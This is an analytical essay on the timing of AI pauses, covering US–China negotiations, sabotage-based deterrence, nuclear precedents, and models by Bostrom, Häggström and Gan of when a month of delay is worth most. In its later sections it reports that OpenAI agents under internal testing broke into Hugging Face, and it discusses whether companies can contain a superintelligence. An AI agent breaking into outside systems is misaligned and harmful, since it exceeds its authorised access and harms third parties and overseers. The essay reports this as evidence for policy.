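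A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause but its rival less willing. In this model, export controls that widen the American lead would therefore make China less willing to agree. Uncertainty also favours an early agreement. If countries become surer how to build superintelligence as it gets closer, *σ* falls and they must fear catastrophe more before they will stop. But frightening incidents may raise that fear at the same time.

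Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control has been growing since 2023. They cite the first global AI safety summit, new safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI. However, President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so government concern can also fall.

The game also makes a pause look easier than it would be. When both states pause, all the risk disappears and one of them still gets superintelligence, which resembles a successful Plan A more than a halt of several decades. The states also choose only once, and the game leaves out verification. So the model refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but it doesn't show that a real treaty would hold.

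### US–China talks in late 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. In China's account, President Xi Jinping said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*).

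Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US rule on renting restricted chips took effect the same day.

None of this limits training or gives inspectors access to a data centre. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and arms agreements often grow from modest first steps like this. But if a treaty's verification takes one to two years to prepare, the two countries are starting late.

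### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how states might restrain one another without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this arrangement, a state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The three think this could be stable if states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

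Deterrence could be an exception to the premise that fast measures are expensive, because a threat that works takes effect quickly and costs little. But deterrence depends on each state knowing when its rival has gone too far. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether it is serving customers or running AI models that improve their successors. A state may therefore attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for certainty and act too late.

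Escalation is a more serious problem. A nuclear-armed government may treat an attack on its largest data centres as the start of a war, particularly if its armed forces depend on them. Even a cyberattack that kills nobody could look like preparation for a larger attack. The threat to attack is also hard to make credible, because a rival may doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a training run.

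States can also hide their chips, spread them out, move them underground or replace the ones they lose. Suppose sabotage destroys half of a country's chips, but its suppliers keep delivering on a schedule that would have multiplied its capacity 2.6-fold in a year. The country recovers its old capacity in about five months, and a year after the attack it is less than three months behind its original schedule. To keep a determined country behind, rivals would have to attack repeatedly or hit the chip factories, and either makes war more likely.

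Plan A's destruction scheme is meant to solve these problems by having both sides declare their chips and agree in advance how the chips can be disabled. This is much safer than a surprise attack, but the countries need a working agreement before they can use it.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence about what force can delay. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Every member of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it. Israel's government said bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. If so, waiting would have made the same attack far more harmful.

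Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Supporters of the raid credit it with much of that delay. In a 2011 study using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. If she is right, the raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years, made little difference, or even brought it closer, depending on what Saddam Hussein would otherwise have done.

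Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009–10. American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the machines within months and kept enriching more uranium. Stuxnet killed nobody as far as anyone knows, though it spread to computers in other countries, where anyone could study its code. It seems to have done little harm for a late measure, but its makers needed years to prepare it, so a government could use such a weapon in an emergency only if it had started work long before.

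### The strikes on Iran since 2025

Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a nuclear weapon in about three to six months if it chose to. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year, according to Middle East Eye (2026). The estimated delay was therefore three to nine months.

The two countries began a much larger war on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran from getting the bomb. Two months later, the estimate hadn't changed, as Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters. The campaign mostly hit conventional military targets, though Israel also struck several important nuclear facilities.

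Other estimates of the delay are much longer. In June, Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put it at three to five years while noting that the uranium remained. The estimates may differ partly because some measure the time needed to rebuild a whole industry, which is much longer than the time needed to make one bomb from stored material. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) gives Iran's stock as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hasn't been able to check the stock since the June 2025 strikes.

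The attacks have had serious consequences. After six months of war, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the fighting was draining American military stocks, according to Ben Ari (2026), in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*. Fuel prices rose. The attacking countries also lost information. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors could no longer visit the bombed sites. A year after the first strikes, Iran hadn't told the agency what had happened to those sites or to the uranium stored there, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*.

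It is too early to know whether the attacks will eventually speed up the programme. In October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities. That is evidence against a rush to rebuild them, but Iran could be working elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. US analysts expected the military action to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai told Israel National News that the strikes had delayed the programme significantly but that Iran could still rebuild it (*The threat from Isfahan*, 2026).

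### Inspections and export controls before the bombs

The 2015 nuclear deal slowed Iran without a war. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed thousands of centrifuges and admitted more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. That gain is about as large as the one from the June 2025 bombing, although the 2015 estimate covers only producing the material, not building the weapon. But the deal took about two years of intensive negotiation, after a decade of pressure. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits.

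The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which inspectors check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, the main supplier countries coordinated their export controls. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded these controls and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Still, the treaty's supporters generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states down. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without ever joining, and North Korea got it after leaving.

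For superintelligence, as for replicators, even one such failure might be too many.

On the whole, these cases support the claim that delaying a programme late does more harm than delaying it early. Safeguards and export controls have slowed many countries with little harm, while the war with Iran has done enormous damage and, according to the May estimate, gained nothing. But the comparison is biased against force, because governments usually bomb only the programmes that treaties and controls have failed to stop, and many countries that accepted inspections may never have wanted a bomb very much.

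## Whether a month of delay is worth more early or late

A late measure can do more damage than an early one and still be the better choice, if people achieve much more with a month gained just before the danger than with one gained years earlier. Premise 4 of the argument for acting early is that the two months are worth about the same, but several writers on AI think the later one is worth far more.

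### Why a late month could be worth more

In a 2022 essay, Larsen and colleagues imagine that AI research continues at its normal pace until a company is about to release a model that could improve itself to a dangerous level. A test then shows that the model is misaligned, so the company stops and warns its competitors. By then there should be more alignment researchers, with a better understanding of the problem. Some of their work has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't replace extra time. The researchers would also have AI assistants, which might make a year of alignment research 5–10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. And they could study systems very like the dangerous one instead of guessing how it would work.

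An early slowdown has some of the same advantages. If stricter publication rules today delay the danger by a year, the field has an extra year to grow and learn. An early slowdown lacks only the advantages that depend on how capable AI is, namely the assistants and the realistic systems to study.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the danger is ten years away, the number of safety researchers grows 20% a year, and AI makes each of them seven times as productive, but only in the final year. If the field does 1 unit of work this year, it completes about 57 units before the danger arrives without any delay. A one-year slowdown now adds 12 units, because it repeats this year's work and makes the field 20% larger at every later stage. A one-year pause at the end adds 43. The late year is therefore worth about three and a half times as much, or three to four times across the essay's range of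 5–10 for the productivity multiplier.

The ratio depends heavily on why the field grows. If people join because they see AI advancing, a slowdown also holds back recruitment. The early year then adds only 1 unit, while the late year still adds 36.

AI assistants would also help the people building stronger models. Larsen and colleagues therefore say their estimate holds only if the assistants speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, or if someone can hold capabilities research back while alignment researchers use the assistants.

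### Few safety researchers, many developers

Larsen and colleagues recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20%. They roughly estimated that an hour of this work would gain the field the equivalent of 1.5–5 hours of research, because a delay gives every researcher more time. In a field of 300 equally productive people, each does a 300th of a year's research. Someone who instead spends the year on buying time makes up for their lost research by delaying the danger by a 300th of a year, or 1.2 days.

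Critics objected that far more people were trying to advance AI. One rough count from the time put them at about 30,000, or a hundred for every alignment researcher. With that many people, 1.2 days of AI progress takes about 100 person-years of work, so one researcher would have to cancel out the efforts of 100 developers. Persuading developers one at a time is unlikely to achieve that, but a safety test that several companies agree to obey might, since a few executives can stop thousands of people from training a model.

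Persuasion meant to delay dangerous AI could also speed it up. One commenter on the essay thought that telling people how powerful and dangerous AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it.

### Using up a lead over a rival

In 2022 Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. Slowing only the careful companies could let one of those competitors build dangerous AI first. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time.

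A company can use each month of its lead over a rival only once. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead and nobody else will slow down. It can delay the danger by at most six months. If it uses four of those months to slow its research today, it will have two left when it has a model worth pausing over. The total delay is the same, but four of the months come early instead of late, and in the example above an early month is worth less than a third as much as a late one.

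A rule that slows every company equally avoids this exchange, at least within one country. Shared safety standards can even add late months, because a company can pause longer if its competitors have to pause too.

### Bostrom's case for speed and then a brief pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. A month's delay could therefore mean up to about 5 million more deaths, if the technology would have worked and could have saved everyone. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is called a person-affecting view. This leaves out future generations, whose survival was central to much of his earlier work.

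His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that a launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life instead, the threshold would be 33%.

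The choice changes once waiting makes a launch safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to a few cases.

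| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because researchers soon finish. It is longest in between. Modest changes in assumptions can matter a lot near the boundary between waiting and not waiting. With a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, it drops to zero.

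These calculations assume that safety work always reduces risk at the same rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that progress is moderate until researchers have a system they could deploy, because before that they can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can probe it, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research, which produces a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out. The best pause usually starts when the system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years.

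A late pause also lets researchers adjust their plans to test results. Bostrom considers seven equally likely levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The researchers can then launch sooner or keep working, which a pause of fixed length wouldn't allow.

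In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best strategy even includes speeding up the research that leads to the system, to reach the windfall sooner. An early month of delay then does more harm than good. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The windfall is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured it.

He also warns that real pauses could go wrong. An early pause might discredit later ones, a national security exemption might move the work into the military, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads are now only a few months long.

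### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Among other things, he objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and says his paper doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström sees this disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion that politicians and AI executives may take literally.

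The omission matters because, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The deaths during a delay are still a loss, but extinction would also prevent every future life.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what living people want, and expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some caution by giving extra years less value the longer a life already is, but this lengthens the waits only moderately.

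The last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would hold even if every number in the paper were right, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is likely to help.

These criticisms mainly concern how long people should delay, and have much less to do with when a month of delay achieves most. If the safety windfall is real, researchers learn more in a month with the finished system than in a month today, regardless of whose interests one counts. Someone who cares about future generations might therefore want both early and late delay, and would have to choose between them only if the ability to delay is limited.

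### The value of a month during the takeoff period

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates when a pause does the most good during takeoff, the period that starts once AI fully automates software engineering. Following Lifland and colleagues, Gan assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk at full speed. In the model, a single developer divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research.

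The danger has two parts. State hazard is the monthly danger of running a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard without changing the total step hazard. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the current model is still running.

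Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both hazards, for the current model and every later one. Let *m* be the knowledge researchers gain in a month, measured so that each 0.69 (ln 2) halves the hazard. Let *w* be the current model's state hazard per month, and let *A* be the total hazard over the rest of the takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*A*), so a 75% chance corresponds to *A* = ln 4, or about 1.386.

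Now suppose the developer pauses for a short time, *d* months, and then continues exactly as it would have done. During the pause, the current model adds *wd* of hazard. Researchers gain *md* of knowledge, which multiplies all the later hazard by e^(−*md*). For a short pause this is about 1 − *md*, so the new knowledge removes *mAd* of the hazard ahead. Subtracting the hazard of waiting and dividing by *d* gives the value of a month:

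*v* = *mA* − *w*

At the start of the takeoff period, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of delay is worth 0.117. The table shows this value over the 18 months, calculated with Gan's formulas.

| Month | Hazard removed by learning (*mA*) | Hazard while waiting (*w*) | Value of a month (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 15.1 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| 15.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
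| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause falls because the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running, and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. It falls suddenly because AI speeds up its own development. Capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, which also contain three quarters of the danger from developing at full speed. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good.

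How late a pause remains worthwhile also depends on how the developer uses its compute during the pause. The figures above assume that safety research keeps its usual 5%. If safety research also gets the half that capabilities research was using, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast, and a pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the compute goes to customers, researchers learn half as fast as usual, and a pause remains worthwhile only until month 14.8.

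### When the best pause starts later

With the extra compute for safety research, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. This result assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge never becomes obsolete. Larsen and colleagues and Bostrom instead expect research to improve when there are better systems to study, so Gan tries other assumptions.

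| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only if research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge fades. Even then, pausing immediately removes about 45 percentage points of risk, and waiting for the best month removes only three more. Month 9.2 is also still early in the growth of capability, which has covered less than a fifth of its range by then.

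Slowing down late can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research raises it by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes developers use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

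The 18 months, the 75%, and the 40% risk under strict regulation that Gan uses to set *m* are all forecasters' judgments, not measurements. Other forecasters give much lower risks, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5–10%. A lower overall risk shrinks *A* and *w* in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the best month to start, but the length of the takeoff period does. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the best start in the last row of the table moves to month 26.1.

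Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If powerful AI remains dangerous afterwards, knowledge gained late can still reduce that danger, so late pauses look better.

### What customers lose

A developer that pauses for a year can then resume its original schedule, a year late, using a much smaller share of its compute. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during the pause, and capabilities research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half. The developer can divide the rest between customers and safety research.

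The most cautious version gives customers nothing until the takeoff period ends at month 30. They lose all the value they would have received from the service in the first two years, and 13% of it over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to 8% even if it is only 69% as productive.

If a regulator can rule out lower productivity than Gan assumes, a version with smaller losses for customers is enough. The developer spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives customers about 39% of its compute. Customers lose 4.1% of the service they would have received over five years, or about half of what they would have received over two, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. The five-year loss looks small partly because AI services grow so quickly that the last three years make up most of the value. These figures don't count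 what customers gain from a better chance of survival.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule in the model can keep monthly risk under Gan's limit without a delay of more than 12 months. The productivity of safety research therefore matters more than the exact month when a pause starts, but nobody has measured it.

### What happens when the pause ends

A pause can leave an overhang of unused chips and methods, which developers can then use all at once. Suppose a developer in Gan's model pauses for the first 12 months, then goes back to giving capabilities research half of its compute. It finishes the takeoff period only 5.2 months late, having made up more than half of the delay.

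The faster catch-up helps in one way: the developer spends less time with each dangerous model before reaching the next. Even if safety researchers learned nothing during the year, the pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. But this estimate assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster progress makes each step riskier by leaving less time to test each model, the overhang could cancel the benefit or do net harm.

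Bostrom adds that people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary home computers can run superintelligence, and then nobody can control it.

A long early pause in training can create a larger overhang than a short late one, because unused chips and methods accumulate for longer. Limits on chip production leave less unused compute, though researchers can still accumulate better algorithms. Regulators can also reduce the jump in capabilities after a pause by lifting restrictions gradually. Gan's developer similarly cuts the share of compute for capabilities research after the pause.

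### What "early" means

Gan's finding that early months are worth more doesn't support slowing AI years in advance, because "early" there means the start of the takeoff period, when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering. Larsen and colleagues would call that period late, since researchers would have capable AI assistants and could study systems close to the dangerous ones. The two analyses are compatible, and together they support a pause after AI becomes very useful for safety research but before it becomes very dangerous to keep running.

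Gan and Bostrom disagree more about the end of the process. Bostrom's pause begins once the system is finished, and he assumes the system can cause a catastrophe only after someone launches it. Waiting therefore does little harm beyond the deaths that would happen anyway, although in one variant he doubles the ordinary death rate. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final model has a state hazard of 0.6 a month, so keeping it for one more month at that level carries a 45% chance of catastrophe.

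Bostrom's plan therefore needs a company that can study a superintelligence without letting it escape or be stolen. Agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into Hugging Face, which is a reason to doubt that companies can do this yet. A pause should begin sooner if companies are less able to contain their systems.

### Preparing early in order to pause late

One way to reconcile the two sides is for governments to set up inspections and legal powers now, while they are cheap, and save most of the delay for when it achieves the most. We can use the costs from the earlier invented example to test whether this is better value.

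In that example, the threat had a 10% chance of being real. Early controls on equipment cost 10 units and had a 50% chance of working, while a late licensing system cost 100 and a forced shutdown cost 1,000. Suppose each measure gains one year, a late year is worth 3.5 early ones, and spending 10 units on preparation ensures licensing is ready in time. A government pays for a late measure only if the threat turns out to be real.

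| Plan | Expected cost | Expected gain, counted in early years | Gain per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early controls | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Late shutdown without preparation | 100 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Preparation, then late licensing | 20 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

The prepared pause gives more than three times as much value per unit of cost as the early controls. It remains better value unless licensing costs more than 600 units instead of 100. The two would tie if a late year were worth only as much as an early one.

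The plan also depends on a warning coming in time and a government acting on it. With the figures above, it beats the early controls if the chance of both happening is above 17%. That threshold is low, but the chance could fall below it if the dangerous part of the takeoff period lasts only three months, or if companies hide how capable their models are.

The early controls are better value than a late shutdown without preparation, unless a late year of delay is worth more than five early ones. Early action can therefore be worthwhile even if Premise 4 is false. A government can also adopt more than one plan, and some early measures, such as a chip registry, help prepare for a pause.

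Governments may have little time left to prepare. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that beats top experts is July 2027, and its median estimates of the takeoff period's length range from 9 to 18 months. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it implies that the takeoff period began in 2026 and that the best time for a pause has arrived or soon will. With ronbodkin's later date of February 2029, the period would begin between August 2027 and May 2028, which gives governments roughly 8 to 17 months to prepare.

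## The case for waiting

Premise 5 of the argument for acting early is that people can recognise a threat while the less burdensome measures still have time to work. Opponents of early action think people usually can't. A government that restricts a technology years in advance has to guess what form the danger will take, and a wrong guess may keep doing harm long after the mistake is clear.

### The Collingridge dilemma

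In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they do, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s, and by the time researchers had strong evidence that it harmed children, refineries and car engines relied on it.

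The late half of the dilemma is much the same as premise 1, that people would have more to stop the longer they wait. The early half is an objection to premise 5, so anyone who cites Collingridge in favour of acting early still has to explain how they know what to restrict. Some public health experts warned about lead in petrol in 1925, so officials had grounds for suspicion long before they had proof. But experts have also suspected technologies that turned out to be harmless, and officials can't restrict every technology that experts suspect.

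Collingridge favored technologies and policies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, a rule that expires after two years is better than a permanent one, and an AI model that its developer can withdraw is better than one that anybody can download.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 using the example of land development. Building over a wild valley destroys it for good, but an owner who waits can still build later, after learning more about the valley's value. Building now can therefore be a mistake even if it looks profitable on average. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies, which should often delay building a factory if they couldn't recover its cost when demand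 is low.

Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of being dangerous, and a government considering a permanent limit on it will learn in a year whether it is. The limit costs 30 units in total, whenever it starts, and prevents 100 units of harm if the danger is real. Adopting the limit now has an expected gain of 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 units. Waiting has a higher expected gain, 0.4 × (100 − 30) = 28 units, because the government then adopts the limit only if the technology is dangerous.

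The gap narrows if the government can repeal the limit. Suppose 5 of the 30 units come in the first year and repeal avoids the other 25. The expected gain from acting now is then 0.4 × (100 − 25) − 5 = 25.

All this assumes that the limit would work just as well a year later. The last two rows of the table drop that assumption and give a threshold for the probability that, if the danger is real, the wait would prove too long. Above that threshold, acting now is the better choice.

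| | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a permanent limit now | 10 | 370 |
| Expected gain from a repealable limit now | 25 | 385 |
| Expected gain from waiting, if the wait is never too long | 28 | 388 |
| Chance above which a permanent limit beats waiting | 64% | 5% |
| Chance above which a repealable limit beats waiting | 11% | 0.8% |

Opponents of early rules are right to favor waiting when the potential harm is moderate, unless the opportunity to act is likely to disappear. But if the harm could be very large, even a small chance of acting too late outweighs the money saved by waiting.

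Both sides can therefore appeal to irreversibility. Regulation can be very hard to undo, as the ban on strep A vaccine trials was, but extinction and some smaller steps, such as publishing a model's weights, are impossible to undo. Arrow and Fisher's example favours restraint, because the irreversible act is the development. Dixit and Pindyck's example supports the opponents of regulation only if a rule, like a factory, has costs that nobody can recover.

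### Rules that miss their target

An early rule may restrict the wrong thing. In 2023, Manheim proposed a ban on unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4. Under that ban, a strict reviewer would have held back the coding and research models of 2025, well before any model could do what OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026. A model's size has also become a poorer guide to its capability, because developers now gain a lot from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem.

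Even recent laws can fail to cover serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were meant to make frontier AI companies disclose serious risks. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach of Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The agents that carried out the breach ran on a model that OpenAI was using only internally.

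Legislators can reduce this problem by letting an agency set technical limits instead of writing them into law. The SAFE AI Act, a bill from December 2026, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve. Officials could change the limits as they learned more. But an agency with that much discretion could misuse it, so legislators have to weigh the risk of badly aimed limits against the risk of abuse.

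### False alarms and credibility

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. The company released it nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Nanotechnology caused similar alarm in 2000, and decades later no one has built a molecular assembler. People who remember such episodes may discount the next warning.

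How much harm a false alarm does to later warnings depends on how likely a real threat is later. Suppose an alarm today has a 10% chance of being right and a 40% chance of persuading governments to act. Raising it has a 4% chance of preventing a disaster. If it is false, suppose governments become only 20% likely to heed the next alarm, rather than 40%. The lost credibility then outweighs the benefit if the chance of a real threat later is above about 22%. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous, but not for several years, therefore has a good reason to keep quiet about weak evidence today.

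A conditional warning carries less of this risk, because nobody can call it false until its condition has been met. It may also become more useful with time. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 post, reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause and quoted their promises to do so. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and the other two had made similar commitments in 2025. The companies did not agree to the long pause Sanders wanted, but he could use their earlier promises to accuse them of breaking their word.

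### When alarm starts a race

When governments hear warnings about a powerful technology, they also learn that it is powerful. A government that knows little about superintelligence has no particular reason to hurry. Once it learns that superintelligence might give one country a decisive advantage, it may see China as the threat and speed up. It will slow down only if it sees the technology itself as the threat. A partly informed government may therefore be more dangerous than one that knows little or one that fully understands the risk.

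The early nuclear age fits this pattern. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and the two countries raced. Some American officials now reason the same way about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

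However, rivals sometimes restrain themselves for national security, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. The valley argument also depends on silence keeping governments unaware of AI's power. But AI companies advertise how powerful their models are, and in the same week as Bessent's remark, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. People worried about the danger can't stop governments from hearing about this, so they can only decide whether governments hear about the risks at the same time.

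### Concentrated power and lost benefits

Controls on AI give power to whoever runs them, and an agreement among companies to slow down can look like a cartel. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that four paying customers filed a proposed class action soon after Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing in September. The suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by coordinating a slowdown.

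Leaving AI alone can concentrate power too, though that doesn't make government control safe. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of IFP point out that companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay will leave the public much further behind. A company might then have a great advantage in hacking or persuasion that no voter or customer had agreed to.

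Delay also postpones cures and economic growth, and Bostrom counts the deaths that would occur in the meantime. This objection is much stronger against a pause than against pacing. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, says that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. If so, patients would wait longer for cures than they would without the slowdown, but progress would be no slower than it is now.

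A less familiar objection is that an early slowdown could make progress faster during the dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that developers might stretch out the intelligence explosion by starting it sooner. If developers find better algorithms now, fewer will remain to discover once AI does the research, so a shortage of chips will limit the later burst of progress sooner. This is a serious point against measures that slow only algorithms. But starting sooner trades lead time for a more gradual explosion, which is worthwhile only if people use the slower, earlier phase to build safeguards.

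### IFP's low-regret alternative

IFP's report makes the most detailed recent case against slowing AI development on present evidence. It examines three claims behind the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace development is a good response.

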